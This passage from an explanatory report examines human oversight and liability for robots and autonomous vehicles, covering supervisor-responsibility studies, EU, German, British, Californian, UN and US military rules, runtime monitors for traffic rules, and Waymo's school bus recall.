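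This partly supports Elish, because a badly designed system did not noticeably reduce the blame on the person operating it. But the people higher up got more blame too, which counts against the idea that the nearest human shields everyone else. The stories were about a nurse and a triage system, so people's judgments might be different for a remote operator they never meet.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how much responsibility supervisors themselves feel. In their simulation, 274 people monitored a delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system grayed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

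Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the other participants. They also felt they had contributed less to it and known less about the situation. Whether participants had two, four or six actions made no reliable difference. The abstract states that participants' judgments of the AI's responsibility didn't vary with the number of actions, but the results show a difference between one action and six.

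No participant in the study could have prevented the final crash, whatever they chose. Those who had several actions to choose from still felt responsible for it, so having options made people feel responsible even when the options were useless. A company could exploit this by giving its supervisors meaningless choices. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that oversight based on them is neither effective nor morally responsible.

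Restricting the actions improved decisions only when a single action remained. That version was safest because the simulated AI always left the right action available until the last situation. Participants with a single action could still reject it, but did so in only about 3% of decisions. A supervisor who only confirms the choice of a company's AI adds little if that AI is as reliable as the simulated one, and has no better action to choose when a less reliable AI is wrong.

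### What the human can change

A more precise way to describe a supervisor's role is by what their answers can change. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) do this with an oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, in this case a person, and continue with the answer. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, leaving aside the option of stopping the program.

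| Type of involvement | Real questions | Example with a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None: the person can only let the machine continue or stop it | The robot proposes one route, and the supervisor accepts or rejects it |
| Endpoint action | One, whose answer is the final result | The robot offers three routes, and the supervisor picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without a fixed limit | The robot and supervisor work out the destination, stops and route together |

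By this classification, a supervisor who approves each crossing is doing trivial monitoring, even though the usual definitions put that person in the loop. "Trivial" describes the person's effect on the computation, and Chiodo and colleagues still consider the power to stop a machine crucial for safety. They say people in this passive position are especially likely to get tired, trust the machine too much and lack the courage to stop it.

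Their paper also sorts failures into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside circumstances. The Tempe crash involved all five, and "human error" covers only one of them. The software misclassified the pedestrian, Uber had removed the second operator, the car gave no alert during the one-second pause, the operator was looking at her phone, and Arizona required little of companies that tested with a person on board.

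Chiodo and colleagues claim there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a system and attributing responsibility for what it does. Every real question a robot asks shows its supervisor something about what it is working on. If it asks whether a bus has active signals, the supervisor learns that it has detected a bus but not determined whether the signals are on. More questions therefore break one large black box into several smaller ones, but they also mix human and machine contributions, which makes it harder to determine whose led to the result.

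"Unavoidable" may be too strong. If a company recorded each question, the picture the supervisor saw and how the software used the answer, an investigator could often explain the result and separate the supervisor's contribution from the software's. The public account of the Austin case contains no such record, which partly explains why the case is hard to judge.

An attribution of responsibility can also be clear but wrong. If a supervisor has only a stop button, investigators can easily establish afterwards that the supervisor didn't press it. They could establish just as easily that the operator of Uber's car in Tempe didn't brake in time, but that alone does not explain why the car depended on her to brake.

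## What the law requires of supervisors, operators and manufacturers

A legislature can decide who pays for a robot's accident without settling who was to blame, but few of the newer laws on robots do this. Most regulate what a supervisor must be able to do and whom a company may assign to the job, and leave injured people to rely on older law on negligence and defective products. The table shows the law as of early December 2026.

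| Regime | Who must be able to intervene | What that person may decide | Who answers for harm | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers of high-risk AI systems | Whether to disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system | No rule on compensation | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in products |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Remote supervisors of autonomous mobile machines | Whether to stop or start the machine, or move it to safety | No rule on compensation | From January 20, 2027 |
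| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody | – | The manufacturer, if the product is defective | To products new to the market after December 9, 2026 |
| Germany | A technical supervisor | Whether to approve a maneuver or deactivate the vehicle | The vehicle's keeper, even without fault | Since 2021 |
| Britain, person in the driving seat | The user-in-charge | How to drive, after taking over | The insurer first | Awaiting regulations |
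| Britain, no such person | A licensed operator | Awaiting regulations | The insurer first | Awaiting regulations |
| California, testing | Remote drivers and remote assistants | Drivers may control the vehicle, assistants may advise it, and both may stop it | Ordinary negligence and product law | Since April 2026 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Depends on the vehicle's design | Depends on the vehicle's design | No rule on compensation | Late January 2027 at the earliest |
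| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators of armed systems | The use of force, with "appropriate" judgment | No rule on compensation | Since 2023, with an update due |

### The AI Act and the robots it leaves out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe stop with a button or similar control. The provider must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. How far these measures must go depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context.

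Article 26 also requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Operators arguably lack that authority if, as in the situation the EDPS describes, they expect trouble for overriding a machine that turns out to have been right.

Neither article sets a response time. A provider might argue that a working stop button is enough, and an injured pedestrian could reply that nobody can "effectively" oversee a collision that happens in 1.5 seconds. Courts have not had to settle this because the duties don't apply yet.

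The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on July 27, 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must now comply from December 2, 2027. AI in products that fall under EU safety law has until August 2, 2028, a year longer than before. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

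Companies get even longer to comply for existing designs. If a company sells one surgical robot of a given model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Few robots keep the same software for years, so how long this exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

Surgical robots are among the few robots that Article 14 is likely to cover directly. The Act sorts products into two lists. Makers of products on the first list, which includes medical devices, elevators and toys, must follow the high-risk rules. For products on the second list, which includes cars, the rules only guide later EU legislation. Robotaxis have been on the second list from the start, and the 2026 amendments moved machinery there, including warehouse arms and most mobile robots that aren't road vehicles.

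The European Commission must write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. (The law firm Lewis Silkin wrote that the Commission "may" do this, but the final text uses "shall".) The requirements must reflect Article 14 of the AI Act and several other articles, but Article 26 is not among them. The manufacturer's duty to provide a way to stop the robot should therefore carry over, but the duty to put a competent person with authority in charge of it may not. EU workplace law separately requires employers to train staff who use machinery.

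The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component, which determines whether much of the AI in products is high-risk. AI that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically face the high-risk duties if its failure endangers nobody, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. In a warehouse robot, software that detects people would count as a safety component, but software that chooses the quickest order for visiting shelves probably would not.

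### The supervisory function for mobile machines

Other rules for machinery take effect much sooner. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces a directive from 2006, and its main provisions apply from January 20, 2027, according to *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* (Murphy, 2026). Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must then have a "supervisory function". HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, describes this as a way for a supervisor to receive information from the machine remotely and stop it safely.

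Through this function, the supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. They can do so only when they can see the machine's working area, directly or on camera, and its protective devices are operational. The machine must show them completely and accurately what it is doing, and alert them to dangers that need their intervention. It must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while it follows a supervisor's order.

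Suppose a warehouse cart stops for a fallen box in the aisle. A colleague removes the box, and the supervisor restarts the cart without noticing someone kneeling behind a shelf. The restart must not disable the cart's ability to detect people, so the supervisor's mistake alone should not cause a collision. In effect, the law requires something like the safety filters and backup controllers that engineers already use.

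The machine may not operate while the supervisory function is inactive. But the regulation defines this supervision as non-permanent, so nobody has to watch the machine all the time, and one person could supervise many carts. It sets no maximum number of carts and no time limit for responding to an alert. If a network failure disabled the function, the whole fleet would apparently have to stop, which in a warehouse is mostly an inconvenience.

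Manufacturers also have to keep a technical file. For autonomous or remotely driven machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the European Parliament and Council (2023) require the file to describe, where appropriate, what the system can and can't do and how the manufacturer tested it. National authorities can demand the source code or programming logic of safety software if they need it to check compliance. An authority could use the file to establish what a cart should have detected without its supervisor's help.

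### Defective products

An injured person in the EU has to rely on national law and the Product Liability Directive for compensation. The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care. Its 1985 version left it unclear whether software was a product. The 2024 version explicitly includes software and applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. Robots already on the market by then generally stay under the old rules, so two robots of the same model could fall under different laws for years.

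A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. When judging this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Manufacturers are also liable for defects caused by their own later updates. These rules address much of Matthias's concern about learning machines, because a manufacturer can owe compensation even if it could not have predicted the particular accident. In many countries, it can still escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

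The injured person has to prove the defect, which is hard for someone who has never seen the software. Courts can therefore order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume a defect if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely and the product is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

The Commission proposed a second directive for claims based on fault in the use of AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims against a careless supervisor or fleet operator therefore depend on each country's law.

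### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it and approve maneuvers. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously.

Suppose a driverless shuttle is behind a broken-down truck and can pass it only by crossing a solid line. Because this would break a traffic rule, the shuttle must first enter a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a maneuver and sends the supervisor data for judging it. The supervisor may approve the maneuver only if the data are good enough and the maneuver would not endanger traffic. If a supervisor specifies a maneuver that would endanger people, the shuttle must refuse it and stay in, or return to, a minimal risk condition. The shuttle must also stop safely if it loses its radio link.

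German law requires autonomous cars to refuse dangerous advice, at least about maneuvers. American robotaxi companies only promise that their cars will do this. It is less clear how the German requirement would apply to a factual answer, like the remote agent's "No" in Austin. A German court could still find that the car failed in its separate duty to obey traffic rules by itself.

The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs the fleet, pays for injuries even if nobody was at fault. The limit on this no-fault compensation for deaths and injuries is 10 million euros per accident, twice the limit for ordinary cars. To recover more, victims would need to prove fault or a defect.

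The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. German law presumes that a driver who injures someone was at fault, but the supervisor doesn't count as a driver, so a claimant has to prove negligence. A trial regulation has allowed remote driving since December 2025, and it treats the remote driver as the vehicle's driver. A supervisor and a remote driver could therefore face different rules of proof for equally careless mistakes.

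### Britain's new legal roles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every self-driving vehicle to have an authorized self-driving entity before it reaches the road. This entity is a company that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The UK Government's explanatory notes to the Act describe the other roles.

If a vehicle can drive itself for only part of a trip, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" while the system drives. During that time, they are not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives and don't have to watch the road. But they must be awake, fit to drive and in the seat, and they may not use a phone. They also remain responsible for insurance, parking, tolls and children's seatbelts.

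When the vehicle needs a human driver, it issues a transition demand. Each vehicle's authorization will specify how long the user-in-charge then has to take over, and the protection ends when that period does. Because drivers can be slow to regain awareness, a short period could leave someone legally responsible for driving before they understand the traffic around them. The Act partly deals with this by requiring the vehicle to cope safely if the person never takes over.

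A vehicle that needs no user-in-charge must have a licensed operator to oversee it. The operator must know where its vehicles are, maintain and insure them, and take general responsibility for safe operation. The government compares this role to a bus company's. The regulator can fine these companies, order them to compensate people or correct a problem, and seek warrants to inspect their remote operations centers. Companies can also commit a crime by withholding safety information from the regulator or providing false safety information.

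An earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay compensation when a self-driving vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the injured person doesn't have to wait while companies dispute whether the software was at fault.

Much of this system is not yet operating. The government can't authorize any vehicle until its Statement of Safety Principles takes effect, and the operator licensing scheme needs its own regulations. In June 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into operation in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026. The Act requires the safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, but it leaves the harder task of turning that phrase into a test to the regulations.

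### Who may sit at the screen in California

California has gone further than Britain in regulating people who drive or assist vehicles remotely. Its April 2026 rules, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants in nearly the same way as SAE International. The requirements in the table come from the testing rules. Separate rules for commercial deployment use the same definitions.

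| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Personal permit from the state | Required | Not required |
| Driver's license | Valid for the past three years | Valid now |
| Crash and violation record | No at-fault crash with an injury, and at most one violation point | No requirement |
| Drunk or drugged driving | No conviction in the past ten years | No requirement |
| Training and certification | For each type of task | For each type of request |
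| Ability to stop the vehicle | Required | Required |
| Company's plan to reduce fatigue | Required | Not required |

The Austin case suggests that assistants can do as much harm as drivers, which weakens the reason for screening them differently. Training assistants for each type of request guards against such mistakes better than requiring a clean driving record. Under these rules, only an assistant trained and certified for questions about school buses could answer one.

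Assistants need a valid license, but the text doesn't require an American one, and nothing in the testing rules obviously excludes Waymo's assistants in the Philippines.

Although assistants mainly advise, they must be able to immobilize the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop in its path, and follow first responders' instructions. During a police stop or inspection, they may make the vehicle move only if an officer directs them to. If a heavy truck needs a detour, remote staff may not choose one using only an ordinary map app, because such apps don't show which roads the truck may legally use.

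The line between remote drivers and remote assistants will still cause disputes. California's definition of an assistant includes a person who alerts the driving system that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition. A remote watcher with a stop button might therefore not need a driver's permit there, although BSI would classify that person as a remote driver. Conversely, a person who uses Waymo's tool to make a stopped car creep forward would need a permit if a state official decided that they were performing part of the driving in real time.

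The rules set no limit on the number of vehicles per assistant or on latency. Instead, a company must explain how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants to have available. It must also report its average and maximum latency and show that its operations can tolerate them. State officials therefore get more information than Senator Markey did, but they have to judge what is acceptable.

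Since July 1, 2026, companies applying to test driverless cars have had to certify that remote staff who know the vehicle's situation will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Waymo's hotline fell far short of that during the San Francisco blackout. The companies must also direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an official request.

Each company must prove that it can pay court judgments of up to $5 million. This makes claimants who win more likely to be paid, but they still have to win under ordinary California law.

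### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring it after launch. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human.

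There are two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members, Britain and Japan. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, falls under a treaty that also includes the United States, Canada and China. Countries have to bring it into their own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the United States planned to ask for public comments on it, while China was preparing a national regulation with additional, more detailed provisions.

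Regulation 185 can't take effect before late January 2027, because a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives treaty members six months to object. More than one-fifth of them would have to object to block it. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

The rules concentrate on the manufacturer and set relatively few requirements for remote work. Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes, when a vehicle has to follow a police officer's instructions, the manufacturer may use remote intervention, hand control to a person in the vehicle, or let the officer drive. Letting the officer drive can take time, as it did for the officer who had to move an unresponsive Waymo car.

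### Human judgment over armed robots

The main US policy on armed robots is the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't cover unarmed machines, such as robots that only carry supplies.

The directive distinguishes three kinds of weapon. An operator selects the targets for a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself, but a person can stop it. Other autonomous weapons need no further human action after activation. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) compares these categories with the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop".

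The directive bans none of the three, as War on the Rocks points out, and it does not require a human in the loop. The article argues that "loop" language wrongly suggests continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons don't have. For example, an air-to-air missile calculates its own intercept after launch. Human judgment comes earlier, when someone decides that a weapon suits a particular target and place.

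"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, according to a US government paper that the Congressional Research Service (2026) cites. Some flexibility is sensible, because a weapon that intercepts incoming missiles has to act faster than one that attacks a building. But such a flexible word makes it hard to show that a commander exercised too little judgment.

The wording may change soon, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered an update within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The deadline was September 3. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) warned about the risks of shortening tests or reducing operators' ability to exercise judgment. A Senate defense bill would put part of the policy into law by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment.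 NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted in June that the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

Even less is in writing internationally. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, writing in December, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That phrase doesn't mention weapons, and a government could claim to satisfy it with anything from human approval of every shot to a general's order to deploy. The two countries' written accounts of a 2024 meeting were more specific, but covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

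### One wrong answer under different laws

Suppose a robotaxi stops at road works because its software can't determine whether a worker is waving it through. It sends the question to a remote assistant, who works for a contractor. The worker is waving to a car in the other lane, but the assistant answers "Yes". The robotaxi sets off and breaks a pedestrian's leg.

The cause of the mistake matters a great deal in some places and hardly at all in others. The assistant may have been careless, answered reasonably from a frozen video image, or never been trained to answer questions about hand signals.

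In Germany, the pedestrian can claim from the keeper in all three cases without knowing which one occurred. The keeper and its insurer can then pursue the manufacturer or the contractor. Proving that the assistant was careless would help the pedestrian only if the damages exceeded the statutory limit, and damages for a broken leg would not exceed it.

The result in Britain should be similar once vehicles are authorized. The assistant neither controlled the car nor watched it continuously, so the car was driving itself and the insurer would probably pay first. Settling responsibility afterwards would be harder. The authorized entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the licensed operator is responsible for oversight. A bad answer from the assistant that the car followed without checking involves both, and the regulations that might divide responsibility between them are unfinished.

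In California, the pedestrian would normally have to prove negligence or a defect. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work, but the assistant works for a contractor, so the robotaxi company might argue that the contractor should pay. The pedestrian could respond that the company chose the contractor, trained the assistant and built the system that relied on the assistant's answer. If the assistant lacked the certification that the state requires, California courts can presume negligence, provided the requirement is meant to prevent this kind of harm. The frozen picture would make the assistant's conduct more excusable and strengthen a claim against whoever designed or ran the connection.

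The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats some digital services, such as a live traffic feed for a navigation system, as parts of a product if the product can't perform one of its functions without them. A robotaxi that waits for a human answer also depends on a service delivered over a network, but it is unclear whether a person's judgment counts as a digital service. If it does, a wrong answer could be a defect, and the manufacturer would pay even if the person answering had been careful.

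If it does not, the pedestrian has to show that the car was defective in some other way. The best argument would be that a safe car would have compared the answer with its own camera data or sent the question to a second assistant. The manufacturer could reply that a car that repeatedly checked its assistants' answers would hold up everyone at the road works. If the court did find a defect, the assistant's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the pedestrian, though the manufacturer could seek a contribution from the contractor.

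A person injured by an armed robot would be in a much weaker position. People who authorize, direct or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, according to the US Department of Defense's summary of its directive. If an operator wrongly confirms that a truck is hostile and the robot fires at it, the operator or commander could therefore face discipline or prosecution. But the directive gives the truck's driver no right to compensation, and US law generally bars lawsuits over combat activities in wartime.

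The assistant at the road works could also face personal consequences. Britain protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, but only someone inside the vehicle can hold that role. A remote assistant does not get this protection, even though they may know less about the road than someone in the car.

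## How rule-breaking is detected, reported and corrected

Lawsuits mostly deal with mistakes that hurt someone. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so nobody claims compensation, and the car may do the same at the next bus unless someone notices. In the compliance loop, people detect a robot's rule-breaking, review it, report it, correct it and check that the correction worked. The table shows a typical loop for a robotaxi company.

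| Step | What a person decides | What that person has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Put the rule in checkable form | An engineer decides which cases count as a breach | The law, maps and past cases |
| Compare behavior with the rule | Nothing at the time, because software makes the comparison | – |
| Review the alert | An analyst decides whether the breach was real and whether it fits a pattern | The car's video and sensor logs |
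| Report | Company managers decide whether the problem is a defect that requires a recall | The logs, and estimates of how often it happens |
| Act | An official decides whether to ask for more, restrict the company or wait | What the company sends, police notices, complaints and news videos |
| Change the software | Company managers decide when to release a fix and whether the cars keep driving until then | Test results |
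| Check the change | Engineers, and sometimes officials, decide whether the breaches have stopped | Records of similar situations since the change |

The company holds most of the evidence at every step. An official sees only what the company hands over and what outsiders happen to notice.

### Writing the school bus rule

A runtime monitor is software that checks a robot's behavior against a rule while the robot is working. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Take the rule that whenever a stopped school bus is signaling ahead, the car's speed stays at zero until the signals end:

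G( (bus ∧ signals) → (v = 0 U ¬signals) )

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if so, then", U means "until", and ¬ means "not". v is the car's speed.

Taken literally, this rule puts almost every approaching car in breach. A car traveling at 35 mph when the lights come on needs about 5 seconds to stop at a comfortable 3 m/s², and its speed is above zero the whole time. The engineer could apply the rule only to cars that have already stopped:

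G( (bus ∧ signals ∧ v = 0) → (v = 0 U ¬signals) )

This version catches a car that stops and then sets off too early, but it misses one that never stops. Catching that car requires a separate rule with a time limit. "Until" causes another problem. In standard temporal logic, it requires the signals to end eventually, so a car waiting behind a jammed stop arm could never satisfy the rule. Engineers can use a weaker "until" that drops this requirement.

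Even deciding which buses the rule covers involves a legal judgment. Texas exempts oncoming drivers when the two directions of a road are physically separated, so the monitor needs a map to tell whether a bus on the other side counts.

### When the monitor shares the robot's mistake

A monitor like this can catch a car that detects its surroundings correctly but takes the wrong action. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the company's school bus recall to this kind of error. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses. After a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, some cars that were yielding to a school bus drove on because their software wrongly determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle. If the software had also registered the flashing lights, a monitor using the same data would have flagged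 the breach as soon as the car moved.

The same monitor could have missed the violation of January 12, 2026, in Austin, for the same reason a safety filter could. If the remote agent's wrong answer made the software record the bus's signals as off, the monitor would have detected no violation when the car drove away. A camera on the bus would still have shown the car passing an extended stop arm.

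Suppose a car misreads the signals on 1 bus in 1,000. A monitor that relies on the car's reading will miss all of these errors. If the monitor instead has its own camera and misreads 1 bus in 100, errors will go undetected on 1 bus in 100,000, provided the two make their mistakes independently. They may not, because fog or a low sun could cause both to misread the same bus.

Separate sensors can still help a great deal, as Volvo's automatic brakes did in simulations of the Tempe crash. A monitor also has to check for the right thing. The one that Lyu and colleagues tested on a robot arm detects unusual internal states, not broken rules, so a similar monitor might not flag a car that routinely passes school buses illegally.

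Monitors can also cause crashes through false alarms. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a center divider and a traffic sign in California. Its diagnostic software had mistaken a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location and shut down the driving system, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. This account comes from a report quoted in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. The monitor should have had a better response than shutting down the driving system while the car was moving.

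### Tickets without a driver

When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, a police officer has no driver to ticket. California's answer is a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which an officer can issue to the company after observing an apparent violation. Officers could start issuing these notices on July 1, 2026, according to the law firm Covington. (The Assembly's paper gives January 1.)

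The company must send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. If the officer saw driving that posed a clear danger of injury and marked the notice for priority review, the company has 24 hours. The officer usually doesn't know why the car acted as it did, but the DMV can learn more by requesting video and data on the car's speed, braking, steering and distance from objects in its path.

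The police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notices they issue to companies, as the California State Assembly points out, so the department relies on companies to forward complaints about themselves. The notices also carry no set penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their license.

Koopman has suggested something like a points system, in which a company whose cars repeatedly commit dangerous violations would have to stop driving in the situations where those violations occur. The limit on violations would have to account for how much a fleet drives. One software driver controls thousands of cars, so a limit designed for one person could ground a fleet that broke the law far less often per mile than a human driver.

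The DMV can also start an inquiry itself by sending a "Preliminary Information Notice", which requires a company to provide information about traffic violations, risky behavior or driving without the right permit.

### Deadlines in an emergency

A 72-hour deadline is too long for a fire crew with a robotaxi in its way, and California sets shorter limits for emergencies. Companies must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated phone line and over a two-way voice link in the car. When officials electronically send an order to clear an area, the company has two minutes from receiving it to act on it.

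At 5:32 p.m. during the San Francisco blackout, the city told robotaxi companies to avoid an area, and Waymo suspended its ride service 23 minutes later. Under the new rule, Waymo would have had until 5:34 to direct its cars out of the area. The deadline applies only to the company's instruction, so a car waiting at a dark signal for an agent's answer might not have moved. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company can still lose part or all of its permit if its cars stay in or enter the area.

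### What companies have to report

For years, companies testing autonomous vehicles in California had to report every disengagement, which was any time the autonomous mode switched off because of a failure or because safety required a person to take over. The new rules require reports of system failures instead, so a company must report a test driver's takeover only if a malfunction kept the driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

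The DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. This complaint is reasonable, since a company that told its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt would look worse than one that told them to wait. The DMV adopted the new measure after companies and other interested parties argued for it.

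The narrower measure leaves more to the company's judgment. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car is about to pass a school bus. If the sensors and software are running as designed, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and that it therefore has nothing to report. The old reports would have included that takeover.

Companies must also report immobilizations, which are stops in a traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, on site or remotely. Each report must include how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Most of Waymo's long stops during the blackout would not count because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

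Hard braking has the most precise definition. During testing, a company must report an event if the car loses at least 3 m/s of speed while braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher. Software can count such events without human judgment. But a company could reduce its reports by making its cars slower to brake, and Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking in Tempe shows how dangerous that can be.

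### From revoking permits to restricting them

Until April 2026, the DMV's only formal penalties were suspending or revoking a permit, and it rarely used them. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and hit a fire truck in August 2023, the department instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet.

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. Cruise lost its driverless permit after claims that it had shown officials the video but paused it before the dragging began. Officials who rely on a company's recording can't assess what the company doesn't show them.

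The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, restrict the areas, hours, road types or weather in which its cars operate, or require a person in the car. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem. This makes it easier for officials to act early, since they no longer have to choose between issuing a warning and stopping a whole city's robotaxi service.

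### The school bus recall

Waymo took about two months to correct the defect in how its software handled school buses. The dates in the table come mainly from Waymo's recall report and the NTSB.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the faulty software widely |
| September 22 | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm is in |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause while studying a rise in such events |
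| October 17 | The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a fix ahead of schedule |
| November 5–17 | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| January 12 and 14, 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more school buses in Austin |
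| November 2026 | NHTSA begins examining whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's field monitoring detected the September 22 event, but the company only later identified it as the first known case of the defect. Outsiders made the problem public. That month, an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, and NHTSA opened its investigation in response to a media report, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

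In Austin, cameras mounted on the buses recorded the violations. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six, Claims Journal reported. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Koopman argues that most of the reports came from Austin mainly because its buses had cameras, while Atlanta depended on witnesses. The counts can't show which city had more violations, because a violation near a bus without cameras goes unrecorded unless somebody sees it.

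While Waymo worked on the software, Austin's school district asked it to stop driving near schools during pick-up and drop-off times, and by Koopman's account Waymo refused. The company believed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse. Settling this would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered, as well as how many they passed.

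The district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The update took until November 17 to reach every car, so some of the five could have involved cars that didn't have it yet, but the January violations happened after every car had it. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified came after Waymo had finished the update. The agency's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles.

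The recall addressed one cause by stopping the software from prioritizing a clear road for the bus over the duty to stay stopped. It would not necessarily help a car that had received wrong information from a remote agent. NHTSA is still investigating what caused the later incidents and has not yet concluded that the fix failed.

Waymo's evidence that its cars have improved includes the absence of school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone sees it and issues one, and schools were closed for part of that time.

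It takes many clean encounters to establish that a rare fault has gone. If a car wrongly passes 1 stopped bus in 500 and a software update changes nothing, the chance of 100 encounters in a row without a violation is still 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. That chance falls to 5% after about 1,500 encounters. If 3,000 cars each encountered a stopped bus once every two school days, the fleet would reach that number in one school day. Waymo could therefore learn quickly whether a fix had worked, provided it detected its own violations reliably. Outsiders can't do the calculation without the number of encounters.

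### Freeway work zones

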